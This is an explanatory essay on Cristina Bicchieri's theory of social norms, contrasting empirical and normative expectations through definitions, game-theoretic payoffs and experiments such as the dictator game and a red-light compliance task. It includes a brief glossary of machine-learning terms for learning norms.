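# Empirical and Normative Expectations: What Social Norm Theory Says About How AI Can Learn Norms

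## What are empirical and normative expectations?

A social norm is an informal rule about how members of a group should behave, such as tipping the waiter, waiting your turn or returning a favour. It is not written into law or enforced by courts, but people who break it may face gossip, scolding or exclusion. Social scientists have studied norms since the nineteenth century and have used the word to mean several things, including what most people do, what most people approve of, and what an individual feels morally obliged to do.

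Older theories offered two explanations of why people conform. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the sociologist Talcott Parsons thought that people absorb norms in childhood until following them becomes a need. In early rational choice models, people comply to gain rewards and avoid penalties. If Parsons was right, it is odd that people pick up new norms quickly when they marry or change jobs. The rational choice models don't explain why people often comply when nobody could catch them.

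Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, built a theory around two kinds of belief that the older accounts tended not to distinguish. An **empirical expectation** is a belief about what others in a group do in a given kind of situation. A **normative expectation** is a belief about what others in the group think one ought to do there. A train passenger who believes that most people in her carriage keep quiet has an empirical expectation. If she also believes that most of them think passengers ought to keep quiet, she has a normative expectation too. She can have either belief without the other, and she can be wrong about both.

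### Bicchieri's definition

The full definition comes from Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*. Let R be a rule of behaviour, S a type of situation and P a population. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P consists of people who meet two conditions:

1. *Contingency.* The person knows that R exists and that it applies to situations of type S.
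2. *Conditional preference.* The person prefers to conform to R in situations of type S, on condition that
   - (a) she believes that a sufficiently large part of P conforms to R in such situations (empirical expectations); and either
   - (b) she believes that a sufficiently large part of P expects her to conform (normative expectations); or
   - (b′) she believes that a sufficiently large part of P expects her to conform, prefers that she conform, and may sanction her behaviour (normative expectations with sanctions).

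Game theorists call these situations mixed-motive, meaning that people's interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperation. A norm applies only to a certain class of these situations. The duty to return a gift may not apply if the gift was a bribe, and a norm of revenge between families usually doesn't apply if the death was proven to be an accident. Norms also vary between populations. Among office workers, "dress-down Friday" is a fashion that anyone may ignore, but a Los Angeles gang may punish a member who ignores its dress code.

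A preference, in the technical sense used here, is a disposition to choose, all things considered. *Diagnosing Norms*, the first chapter of Bicchieri's 2016 book *Norms in the Wild*, gives the example of someone who loves chocolate ice cream but is allergic to it and so chooses vanilla. That person likes chocolate better but prefers vanilla. A preference is conditional if it would change when certain beliefs changed. Suppose a man who tells the truth without thinking about it discovers that everyone around him lies. If he would then start lying too, his preference for honesty was conditional, even if he had never noticed. Because people can be unaware of such conditions, Bicchieri calls her definition a "rational reconstruction". She thinks people mostly conform automatically, without running through the clauses of the definition before they queue or tip, and that the supporting beliefs become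 apparent when something disrupts those beliefs.

Clauses (b) and (b′) allow for different motives. Some people conform because they fear a penalty or hope to please. Others conform just because they accept that what people expect of them is reasonable. For example, a traveller who tips at a diner she will never visit again has little to fear from the waiter. Clause (b′) requires only that others might respond to a breach, with anything from a frown to exclusion. In Bicchieri's view, guilt can't replace the expectations because it presupposes them. Someone who has been lied to all over town is unlikely to feel bad about lying, even after he hears that the town expects him to be truthful.

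"Sufficiently large" doesn't specify a number. Each person has her own threshold for the share of others who must comply or approve before she complies, and her compliance depends on whether she *believes* the group has reached it. Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, suggest thinking of at least a majority, but leave the exact share to be measured.

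Bicchieri later changed the wording. The 2006 clause (b) is about what others "expect", which could mean a prediction or a demand, and her commentary allows for both. The 2016 version specifies a belief about what others think one *ought* to do. It also replaces the whole population with a "reference network", the people whose conduct and opinions matter to the person choosing. Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, prefers the later wording because the earlier one allows a norm to consist entirely of predictions, preferences and penalties, with no "ought".

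### A norm can exist without anyone following it

Under this definition, a norm can exist without being followed. Bicchieri distinguishes a rule's conditional followers, who know the rule and would conform if they had the right expectations, from its actual followers, who have those expectations and therefore prefer to conform. A norm exists if there are enough conditional followers, even if they don't follow it because they doubt that others comply or because situations of type S no longer arise.

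Her example of the second case is the Ik, a people of north-eastern Uganda. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who worked among them in the 1960s, reported that they were starving and went to great lengths to avoid receiving gifts or having to share. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could help and earn a favour in return. They hunted alone and in secret because a hunter who met someone on the way home would have to share the catch. Bicchieri points out that this behaviour makes no sense unless the Ik still felt bound by the rules of sharing and reciprocity. They were avoiding situations in which the rules applied, not breaking the rules, so an observer who only counted acts of sharing would have concluded that they had no such norm.

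Turnbull drew a similar conclusion, but his portrait of a selfish culture has not held up. Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020), in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, note that his fieldwork coincided with a severe famine, and that the linguist Bernd Heine, who visited in 1983, found the account so inaccurate that he sometimes felt he was meeting a different people. Townsend saw households sharing food day to day. Of 60 Ik asked about the earth spirits, 46 said that the spirits make trouble for people who do not share. The researchers also gave 120 adults roughly a day's wage each, to divide as they liked with an anonymous member of their community. On average they gave away 30 per cent across four versions of this game, and gifts in the plain version were similar to those in other societies. This supports Bicchieri's reading, which requires that the Ik had sharing norms even while they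 evaded them. The evidence for the evasion is weaker, since the stories of night-time roofing come from Turnbull.

### What I think, and what I think they think

A normative expectation is easy to confuse with a **personal normative belief**, which is what someone thinks ought to be done, whatever others think. Bicchieri and colleagues separate the two by asking whether a belief is about other people and whether it contains an "ought". The examples in the table concern withholding colostrum (the first milk) from newborns, a practice Bicchieri often discusses.

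| | Not about other people | About other people |
|---|---|---|
| **No "ought"** | Factual belief: "Colostrum is dangerous for the baby." | Empirical expectation: "Mothers here don't feed it to their babies." |
| **An "ought"** | Personal normative belief: "A mother shouldn't feed it to her baby." | Normative expectation: "Women here think a mother shouldn't feed it to her baby." |

A health worker might change both entries in the left-hand column without changing what the mother does. In a case from Sierra Leone that Lawless quotes from Bicchieri, a new mother has learned that colostrum is healthy, but her mother-in-law and the village's older women are not persuaded, and she goes along with them. Her own opinion has changed, but she acts on her beliefs about their opinions, which have stayed the same.

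This is one reason attitude surveys can be poor guides to behaviour. According to *Diagnosing Norms*, general attitudes correlate weakly, if at all, with behaviour, although the correlation is stronger when the question is about the exact behaviour the researcher later measures. Answers to "Do you approve of X?" reveal personal normative beliefs. To find a social norm, the researcher also has to ask what respondents think their neighbours approve of. The two sets of answers can differ across a whole community, as in pluralistic ignorance, where most members privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that most others accept it.

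### Habits, conventions, norms and moral rules

We can classify most collective behaviour by asking whether people would carry on if they thought that others had stopped, and whether they would if they thought that others no longer cared.

| Kind of behaviour | Depends on empirical expectations? | Depends on normative expectations? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | No | No | Wearing a coat in winter |
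| Descriptive norm | Yes | No | Taking up a new fashion |
| Convention | Yes | No | Driving on the right |
| Social norm | Yes | Yes | Returning a favour |
| Moral rule | No | No | Not killing people one dislikes |

People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter, and everyone there expects everyone else to. These expectations don't affect what people do, because each person has her own reason to keep warm. Moral rules look the same in the table, but people follow them because of a personal normative belief that doesn't depend on whether others agree. Bicchieri adds that this commitment is unconditional "at least in principle". She notes that the testimony of concentration camp survivors shows how far it can give way when murder becomes routine.

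The term "descriptive norm" has two uses. Psychologists call what people commonly do a descriptive norm and what people commonly approve of an injunctive norm. *Behavioral contagion on social media* illustrates the difference with organ donation, which many people think is noble but far fewer sign up for. Bicchieri uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly, for a pattern that people prefer to follow *because* others follow it. A woman who bought a miniskirt in the 1960s because miniskirts were "in" was following a descriptive norm in this sense. Wearing a coat in Pittsburgh is just as common, but it isn't a descriptive norm in this sense because people do it to keep warm, whatever others do.

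A convention is a descriptive norm in which everyone wants to match everyone else, as drivers do when they choose a side of the road. Other descriptive norms, such as fashions, can be one-sided, since trendsetters may not care who copies them. A convention exists only while people follow it, whereas a social norm can exist even when nobody does. Bicchieri admits that these boundaries are not always sharp in practice. People blame a driver on the wrong side of the road as well as avoid him, because he endangers them, and so the convention has started to turn into a social norm.

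The same conduct can fall under any of these headings. Bicchieri and colleagues use child marriage as an example. Parents may marry off a daughter early because they can't afford to keep her, which is a rational response to poverty. They may also do it because families there have always done it, because they personally believe girls must be chaste, because other families do it, or because they believe others would condemn them for waiting. The weddings might look identical, but the remedies differ. Money or schools may be enough for poor parents acting independently, but where parents' choices depend on what their neighbours do and think, the neighbours have to change together.

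### How a norm changes the game

A driver who expects everyone else to keep right has enough reason to keep right herself. Social norms are harder to sustain because following them usually means giving something up. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that in collective action, if I expect everybody else to contribute, I may be even more tempted not to. Bicchieri's definition therefore requires normative expectations as well as empirical ones.

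The standard model of this temptation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The scores run from 4 for a player's best outcome to 1 for the worst, with the row player's score listed first.

| Without the norm | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **I cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **I defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other player cooperates, I get 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, I get 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defection is better either way, so two players who reason like this end up with 2 each when they could have had 3.

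Now suppose that both players know of a norm of cooperation and have the expectations that activate it. According to Bicchieri, their preferences change, and this changes the game they are playing.

| With the norm | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **I cooperate** | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |
| **I defect** | 2, 1 | 3, 3 |

The payoffs for mutual cooperation have risen from (3, 3) to (4, 4), and those for mutual defection from (2, 2) to (3, 3). A lone defector's payoff has dropped from 4 to 2, so a player whose partner cooperates now does better by cooperating too. This is now a coordination game, in which each player wants to match the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, meaning that neither player would want to change their choice if the other kept theirs. The norm makes cooperation worth choosing for someone who expects cooperation in return, but it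 does not guarantee that the players will reach the better equilibrium.

We can calculate how confident that person needs to be if we treat the scores, which are only rankings, as measures of how much each outcome matters. Let *p* be the chance that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and defecting is worth 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better when *p* is above one half. In the original game, cooperating is never better, whatever the value of *p*. Bicchieri makes a similar point by supposing that a player may meet either a fellow norm follower or someone still playing the old dilemma. A player who thinks followers are common enough will cooperate, but she may go back to defecting after a few partners defect.

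The new preferences in the second table don't have to be assumed, because Bicchieri has a formula that derives them from the old payoffs. *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020) restates it. A player's utility is her own material payoff minus *k* times the largest loss that a breach of the norm inflicts on another player who kept to it. The number *k* measures how much she cares about the norm, and at zero she is purely self-interested. Suppose the scores in the first table are dollars and the norm is to cooperate with those who cooperate. A lone defector gets 4 dollars and leaves her partner with 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2, so her utility is 4 − 2*k*. Cooperating would have given her 3, so she cooperates with a cooperator whenever *k* is more than one half. If *k* is above 1, the formula ranks the four outcomes as in the second table: mutual cooperation,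 mutual defection, cheating, being cheated.

That order also distinguishes a norm follower from a kind person. A benevolent person would rather be cheated than cheat, at least when the stakes are low, but a norm follower need not feel that way. She cooperates because she expects others to cooperate and thinks they expect it of her. Without those beliefs, she may see no reason to be the one who loses out. Bicchieri and Sontuoso therefore warn against treating norms as a fixed taste for fairness, since what people consider fair varies with the group and the setting.

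### A rival definition

Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood put forward the main alternative in *Explaining Norms* (2013). On their account, a principle is a norm in a group if and only if it meets two conditions. First, a significant proportion of the members hold normative attitudes that correspond to the principle, such as believing that one ought to follow it or being disposed to disapprove of those who don't. Second, a significant proportion of the members know that a significant proportion hold such attitudes. The definition does not require compliance or a preference for complying. According to the four philosophers, the function of norms is to make people accountable to one another.

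Brennan and his co-authors base their arguments on invented peoples. Nearly all the "Moldovans" think it wrong to urinate in public swimming pools, disapprove of anyone who does, and feel guilty when they do it themselves. Most of them do it anyway and hide it. Brennan and his co-authors say the Moldovans plainly have a norm against urinating in pools, so a norm can't require a practice of compliance. This objection doesn't work against Bicchieri, because she too says that a norm can exist when nobody follows it, as Henderson (2014) points out in a review of *Explaining Norms*.

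The case of another invented people, the "Philanthropians", is closer to the real disagreement. They judge that everyone must give half their income to the poor, and they disapprove of those who give less. But none of them wants to give, even if the others do. Brennan and his co-authors count this as a norm, but Bicchieri's definition excludes it because nobody has the conditional preference it requires. Henderson finds the case hard to believe, since the Philanthropians supposedly condemn people for keeping their money while not caring what people do with it. He suspects that a real normative attitude comes with some preference. If so, such cases will be rare in real life.

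The definitions also give different answers when people are mistaken about each other's attitudes, which is fairly common. Suppose that most villagers privately think a rule is pointless, but each believes that the rest support it. They may go on obeying it for years. Bicchieri's definition counts the rule as a social norm because it depends only on what people *believe* about one another. Brennan and his co-authors have to say that there is no norm, since the supporting attitudes don't exist and so nobody can know of them. They consider the permissiveness of Bicchieri's definition a weakness, while Lawless considers it a strength. Lawless seems right if the aim is to predict conduct, because the villagers act on their beliefs about each other, whether or not those beliefs are true. An investigator who polled only private opinion would report that the village had no norm and be unable to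 explain why everyone obeyed the rule.

Gaus (2014), in his review of *Explaining Norms*, defends Bicchieri on more general grounds. He argues that a definition meant to explain behaviour should be judged by its predictions, even if it sometimes departs from how English speakers use the word "norm". He also objects that the rival account leaves out personal norms, the commitments that someone keeps whatever the group thinks, such as opposing slavery in a society that accepts it.

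Lawless's deeper objection applies to any theory that builds norms out of individual attitudes. The new mother in Sierra Leone defers to her mother-in-law in particular. If mothers throughout the community do the same, he argues, some norm must already give mothers-in-law that authority, and a definition that starts from the reference network takes that norm for granted. Bicchieri's theory can still describe what the mother does once the network is in place. But anyone trying to learn a community's norms from outside would have to find out whose approval counts and what those people approve of.

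### Terms from machine learning

A norm learner is an artificial system that infers some or all of a community's norms from evidence. The evidence may be of conduct, such as recorded behaviour or demonstrations, or of approval, such as stated rules, ratings, praise and sanctions. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's behaviour and infers what reward that person could have been pursuing. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then write and answer questions. In training from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers use those judgements to adjust the model towards answers that people prefer. They often train a second model to predict the judgements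 and use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning.

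## Which expectation moves people when the two conflict?

Empirical and normative expectations usually point the same way. People expect others to queue and also expect others to think that people ought to queue. But suppose a new clerk believes that her colleagues all think she ought to refuse bribes, and that they all take bribes themselves. Economists and psychologists have tried to find out which belief has more influence, mostly with small games played for money. In these games they can measure each belief separately, or try to change one and see whether behavior changes.

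### Measuring what people expect

Empirical expectations are fairly easy to measure. The experimenter asks a participant to guess what share of earlier participants did something, and pays more the closer the guess is to the recorded share. The payment gives people a reason to think about the question and answer honestly.

Normative expectations are harder to measure, because nobody keeps a record of what a group approves of. In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) solved this by asking some participants what one ought to do and then having others guess those answers. The method collects both personal normative beliefs and beliefs about them, so it can also detect pluralistic ignorance.

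The economists Krupka and Weber (2013) introduced a one-step alternative in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*. Raters read about a choice and every action available to the person making it. They rate each action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", and they earn money for giving the same rating as most other raters. A rater who sees nothing wrong with keeping a windfall, but thinks others would frown on it, therefore has a financial incentive to rate it inappropriate. Raters could match each other on any answer, so Krupka and Weber rely on the raters' shared culture to make one answer stand out.

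Raters using this method might find it easier to agree on what people usually do than on what people approve of. Their answers would then partly reflect empirical expectations. The method also doesn't record the raters' own opinions, so it can't show whether a norm rests on a mistake about what other people think.

Krupka and Weber used the ratings to predict behaviour in the dictator game. In this game one player, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous partner, who has no say. They assumed that the dictator's utility from an action *a* is

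*u*(*a*) = *V*(π(*a*)) + γ*N*(*a*)

Here π(*a*) is the money she keeps, *V* is how much that money is worth to her, *N*(*a*) is the action's social appropriateness on a scale from −1 to 1, and γ is how much she cares about acting appropriately. Suppose she can keep 10 dollars or give away half, *V* counts dollars, and raters score keeping everything at −0.8 and sharing at 0.8. Sharing costs her 5 dollars and gains her 1.6γ, so she shares if γ is above about 3.1. If a different description of the game raises the score for keeping everything to −0.2, sharing gains her only γ, so she shares if γ is above 5. Someone with a γ of 4 would share under the first description but not the second, although the sums of money are identical.

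This is roughly what happened in the experiments that Krupka and Weber analysed. Small changes to the dictator game had produced large and puzzling changes in giving, and one group's ratings of social appropriateness explained most of the variation in another group's choices. Dictators were willing to give up about 5 dollars to do something socially appropriate rather than inappropriate, and this amount was fairly stable across experiments. Normative expectations can therefore predict behaviour quite well. But unlike Bicchieri and Xiao, Krupka and Weber did not test them against conflicting empirical expectations.

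### Conflicting messages

Bicchieri and Xiao sent dictators messages before they chose. A conduct message reported what most participants in another session had done, and an approval message reported what most of them thought one ought to do. Each message came in a fair version, in which the partner received at least 40 per cent of the money, and a selfish version, in which the partner received 20 per cent or less. Some dictators saw one message. Others saw one of each kind, and in two of the treatments the messages clashed:

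| | What most others did | What most others thought right |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflict treatment 1** | Shared selfishly | Sharing fairly |
| **Conflict treatment 2** | Shared fairly | Sharing selfishly |

When dictators saw a single message, more of them shared fairly after a fair message than after a selfish one, whether the message was about what others did or what they approved of.

Accounts of the conflict treatments differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only the conduct message affected behaviour. If so, more dictators should have shared fairly in treatment 2 than in treatment 1, but Raihani and McAuliffe (2014) point out in *Dictator Game Giving* that the percentages of fair splits did not differ between them. Bicchieri and Xiao found the conduct effect when they looked at each dictator's beliefs. Dictators who expected others to share fairly were more likely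 to do so themselves. Once the analysis took those expectations into account, beliefs about what others thought right made no significant difference.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because Bicchieri and Xiao controlled which messages each dictator saw but not what the dictator then believed. Generous people may assume that others are generous too, in which case their generosity would explain the belief rather than result from it. Comparing the messages themselves avoids this problem, but that comparison found no difference. Every group also saw a message, so the experiment can't show whether the conflict made people more selfish than they would otherwise have been.

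The level result is what we would expect from Bicchieri's definition. On this reading, neither expectation outweighs the other. Each conflict treatment removes one of the two expectations her conditional follower relies on, so the follower may feel free to keep the money in either treatment.

A more cynical explanation is that people faced with two standards choose the one that lets them keep more money. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 2010 experiment by the same two researchers in which an investor could send money to a trustee, who could then send some back. When both started with the same amount, returning money was both a fair exchange and a step towards equality, and most trustees returned some. When the investor started with twice as much, returning money was still reciprocal, but keeping it made the two more equal, and most trustees kept it. A dictator who hears one message that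 excuses selfishness may likewise use the excuse, whether the message is about what others do or what they approve of.

Dictators also seem to consider conduct no more important to know about than approval. In *Words or deeds?*, Xiao and Bicchieri (2012) let dictators choose which of the two to see information about. When the information was free, most looked at some, and they were equally likely to choose either kind. More than 80 per cent would not pay even a very small cost to see either.

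### When approval has the stronger effect

Raihani and McAuliffe tested the two kinds of message separately and included the comparison group that the earlier experiment lacked. They recruited 1,200 Americans online as dictators, gave each a dollar to divide, and showed each a single sentence. Some read that most players gave at least a certain amount, either 20 or 50 cents. Others read that "it is suggested" that they give at least one of those amounts. The control groups read an irrelevant fact about the ages of people on the website. This fact included the number 20 or 50, in case the number alone affected their gifts.

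The suggestions multiplied the odds that a dictator would give at least the target amount by about 1.7 when the target was 20 cents and 2.6 when it was 50 cents. The conduct messages had no clear effect. For the 50-cent target, the estimated odds were about 1.4 times those of the control group, but the data were also compatible with no effect.

Raihani and McAuliffe's experiment does not establish that approval matters more than conduct. The suggestion appeared to come from the experimenter, and they acknowledge that dictators may have been obeying an authority. Bicchieri and Xiao's approval messages reported the opinions of other dictators, who had no such authority. The conduct messages may also have contained little new information, since half the dollar was already the most common gift. Some dictators may not have believed those messages, although Raihani and McAuliffe think this unlikely.

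Schram and Charness came closer to testing the approval of peers in *Social and Moral Norms in Allocation Choices in the Laboratory* (2013). They varied whether dictators received advice from other participants, who had no money at stake, and whether the dictators' choices became public. The published version, *Inducing Social Norms in Laboratory Allocation Choices* (2015), reports that choices responded to a combination of being observed and sharing an understanding of what one should do.

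An experiment by Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, shows how much being observed can matter. It used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division of money and the responder either accepts it or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. The proposer could split 10 dollars evenly, take 8 and offer 2, or let a coin decide between those divisions. Most participants believed that most others considered both the even split and the coin fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when responders would know that they had used it. When responders knew about the coin but couldn't tell whether the proposer had tossed it, the most common choice was to take the 8 dollars, since a responder who received 2 might attribute it to an unlucky toss.

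These proposers knew what others considered fair, but many stopped acting on it once they could hide what they had done. Information about what others approve of may therefore have seemed to have little effect in some experiments because the players were anonymous.

### Waiting at a red light

The largest set of experiments on these questions removed nearly every other reason to comply. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, studied 14,034 participants, most of them American workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then over a finishing line. They started with a dollar and lost five cents every second. The light turned green after 12 seconds. Participants read that the rule was to wait for green, but also that they would earn the most by going as fast as possible.

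Participants who jumped the light harmed no one and were not punished, while waiting cost more than half of the money. Even so, 70 per cent waited. Among those who first had to answer questions about how much they could earn by waiting or by jumping the light, 58 per cent waited.

People formed both kinds of expectation even about this pointless rule. In a test using Krupka and Weber's method, 90 per cent of observers rated jumping the light as socially inappropriate. Other observers guessed what share of people had waited, and their median guess of 60 per cent was close to the true figure.

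To find out whether these expectations affected behaviour, the researchers asked 158 people what they would do in five scenarios. In the first, 0 to 20 per cent of others disapproved of jumping the light, and in the last, 81 to 100 per cent did. Another 159 people saw scenarios that varied how many others waited.

| | Scenarios varied others' disapproval | Scenarios varied others' compliance |
|---|---|---|
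| Complied when the share was lowest | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| Complied when the share was highest | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| Complied in every scenario | 19% | 20% |
| Complied only above some threshold | 30% | 31% |
| Never complied | 29% | 34% |
| Followed no consistent pattern | 22% | 15% |

Both expectations affected compliance, and the effects were of similar size. Compliance rose by about 21 percentage points as disapproval became more common, and by about 27 points as compliance by others became more common. The gap is not good evidence that others' conduct matters more, because when the researchers combined these results with those of a repeat experiment, the increases were 20 and 23 points, with widely overlapping margins of error.

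This did not test what happens when the two expectations conflict, however, because people who learned how many others disapproved were not told how many complied. They may have guessed. Someone who reads that almost everyone disapproves of jumping the light will probably assume that most people wait.

The researchers also tested what happens when people see others break the rule. Participants did the task once alone and then again while watching between one and six other circles that replayed the moves of earlier participants. Among people who repeated the task alone, 77 per cent waited at the light. A single rule-breaker in a group of two or more reduced that share by about eight percentage points. When all six others broke the rule, 55 per cent still waited.

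Watching everyone else wait at the light affected compliance much less than watching others jump it, and the slight increase could have been due to chance. This may be partly because few people were left to persuade, since about 30 per cent of those in the scenario experiment never complied whatever others did. The effect of bad examples also lasted, as people who had watched others jump the light were more likely to jump it when they later did the task alone.

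Seeing violations also changed normative expectations. In an additional experiment with 490 people, those who had watched others break the rule thought waiting was just as appropriate as before, but jumping the light was less inappropriate. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) found a similar connection in six studies with 2,671 participants. They told people that either 20 or 80 per cent of others did something, and measured beliefs about others' approval before and after. Learning how common a behaviour was changed those beliefs.

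An experimenter who tells people that a rule is often broken gives them reason to expect both more violations and less disapproval if they break it too. This makes it harder to say which expectation is stronger, because some of the influence we attribute to what others do may pass through beliefs about what they approve of. In the office where everyone takes bribes, for example, the clerk may start to doubt that her colleagues mean it when they condemn bribery.

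### Do people follow norms for their own sake?

The discussion so far has assumed that people comply because of what they believe about others. The philosophers Daniel Kelly and Taylor Davis object that people often follow norms for their own sake. On their view, someone who has absorbed a norm feels that she must comply, largely regardless of what others do or think. A pluralist version of the objection is that people in the same group follow the same norm from different motives, so Bicchieri's conditional preference describes only some of them.

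According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people who have fully internalised a norm should make the same choices whether or not they expect others to conform. About a fifth of participants in the red-light task did so, waiting in every scenario. Gächter and colleagues attribute this to an intrinsic respect for rules.

In another version of the task, the rule had a purpose: jumping the light cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. Overall compliance rose by only seven percentage points, but the share who complied in every scenario rose from about 26 to 39 per cent. This supports the objection, because most norms people care about protect somebody. A test that uses a pointless traffic-light rule may underestimate how many people would keep a promise whatever their neighbours did.

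However, among people who waited at least once, about 45 per cent had a threshold and fewer than 30 per cent always complied. The rest followed no consistent pattern, which neither theory explains. Some of them may have misunderstood the task.

One reply from defenders of the conditional account is that Bicchieri's definition leaves room for people whose preference is unconditional. A woman who would always wait at the light is following a personal or moral rule that matches the norm. This is consistent with the definition, but defenders who say it concede the pluralist's main point. If two people wait at the same light for different reasons, a theory of social norms explains the behavior of only one.

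A better reply is that the experiment may have overcounted unconditional followers, because no participant faced a scenario in which hardly anyone complied and hardly anyone disapproved. Someone who waits when nobody else does may still do so because she believes others think she should. Gächter and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound on respect for rules, but it could be too high if it includes such people. An experimenter would have to vary both expectations for the same person to settle the matter.

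Bicchieri also suggests that people comply when they are anonymous and have nothing to gain because they learned the norm in small groups that could monitor them and retaliate. They then carry the norm into new situations as a "default rule", and drop it only if following it means giving up too much. Waiting at the light cost about 60 cents, which may not have been enough to make people reconsider. Such a default would look the same in the data as respect for the rule. But it would also mean that some compliance doesn't respond to current expectations, at least for a while, which is much of what Kelly and Davis claim.

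Expectations about others therefore explain only part of the red-light results. They explain why compliance rises and falls by 20 points or more, but not why about a third of people will wait when hardly anyone disapproves of jumping the light, or why some people never wait.

### Outside the laboratory

The exact percentages probably don't carry over to everyday norms. The participants risked small amounts of money on a rule that a stranger had just announced, and most made a single decision after seeing what others did. Gächter and colleagues add that their rule demanded patience, and that social norms usually emerge from people's dealings with one another rather than from an announcement. Most importantly, the "others" were strangers. The new mother in Sierra Leone cares about the opinion of her mother-in-law, whom she will see every day, while the participants only read a line of text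 about anonymous people. These games may well underestimate how much approval influences people.

The general pattern is more robust. About 60 per cent of students waited at the light in a laboratory in Nottingham, and 55 per cent of a Swedish sample followed the rule in an abstract version of the task. In a different task, where the rule was to put balls in the less profitable of two buckets, 56 per cent of participants across five countries complied. The influence of peers also seems realistic. Each additional percentage point of rule-breaking among the circles on the screen raised a participant's own rule-breaking by 0.19 points, compared with an estimate of 0.13 from other laboratory and field experiments.

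Field experiments have also set conduct against approval, with mixed results. Raihani and McAuliffe describe a study in an American park where visitors were stealing pieces of petrified wood despite signs prohibiting it. When researchers added a sign saying that many past visitors had taken wood, theft became more likely, so evidence of conduct weakened an explicit rule. But in a study of littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues, evidence of disapproval limited the effect of a bad example. An accomplice of the researchers dropped litter in a place already full of it. People who saw this were less likely to drop their own if someone had swept the existing litter into piles.

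Cialdini argues that people follow whichever norm has their attention. The swept piles reminded people that somebody disapproved of littering, while the sign in the park drew attention to the visitors who stole. This could also explain some of the disagreement between the dictator experiments, in which participants saw different things just before they chose.

A study of 287 American households suggests that a small sign of approval can be enough to stop people from copying their neighbours. Researchers told each household how its energy use compared with its neighbours'. Those that used more than average cut back, but those that used less began to use more. When the researchers added a smiling or sad face to show approval or disapproval, the frugal households no longer increased their use.

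## How can a norm last when conduct and approval diverge?

Some norms last for years even though people's conduct doesn't match what they approve of. Drivers who condemn speeding often speed. Villagers may punish a neighbour for breaking a rule that hardly any of them likes. A hunter who accepts that he ought to share his catch may hunt alone so that nobody can ask him for any. These gaps have different causes, and a remedy that works for one can make another worse.

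### Rules that people demand but often break

Corruption can persist even where almost everyone condemns it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can bring a society close to collapse without prompting people to overhaul the system. A clerk who refuses bribes while her colleagues take them gives up the money and does little to change the system.

She also has an excuse. Bicchieri (2014) notes in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that people accept "nobody else pays" as a reason for not paying one's dues, but would not accept "the other soldiers did it too" as a reason for killing prisoners. Someone can use the excuse about dues and still think that everyone, herself included, should pay if the others did. People can therefore keep supporting a rule after they stop following it.

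The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a large group of thieves moving into an honest community. In time the residents stop expecting honesty and see no reason to be honest themselves, and the norm probably ceases to exist. But under Bicchieri's definition, the norm might still exist even if it isn't followed, as long as enough residents would be honest again if they expected honesty from others.

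Erosion also need not continue until nobody complies. The red-light experiments of Gächter and colleagues allow a rough calculation, which is an illustration and not one of their results. In the scenarios, 28.5 per cent said they would wait when very few others did, and 56 per cent when nearly everyone did. If we treat "very few" as 10 per cent and "nearly everyone" as 90 per cent, a straight line between the two results has a slope of 27.5 ÷ 80, or about 0.34. When *c* per cent of others comply, the share who will comply next is then roughly

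25 + 0.34*c*

Suppose everyone sees how many people complied in the last round and expects the same number to comply in the next. Suppose also that people behave as they said they would. In the first two columns of figures below, compliance starts at different levels and people's disapproval of rule-breaking stays constant. In the third, rule-breaking has become more acceptable, so ten percentage points fewer people comply at every level of *c*.

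| Round | Starting at 60% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 60%, weaker disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 46% | 32% | 36% |
| 2 | 41% | 36% | 27% |
| 3 | 39% | 37% | 24% |
| 4 | 38% | 38% | 23% |

Compliance settles near 38 per cent from either starting point. Each person who stops complying discourages others, but because the slope is below one, each loss causes a smaller loss in the next round and the decline levels off. Weaker disapproval lowers the final level by 15 percentage points, 10 directly and 5 because the people who stop complying discourage others. This matters because people who watched others jump the light did come to think that jumping it was less inappropriate.

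The exact figures are not a forecast, since they are based on what people said they would do, and more than half of those who actually watched six others jump the light still waited. A straight line also rules out sudden change. If many people had thresholds close together, the slope would exceed one in that range, and a small drop in compliance could grow into a large one.

### Rules that most people privately reject

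In *Growing Unpopular Norms*, Merdes (2017) describes unpopular norms as norms that people maintain against their own interests without outside coercion. One explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which people go along with the norm because they wrongly think that others accept it.

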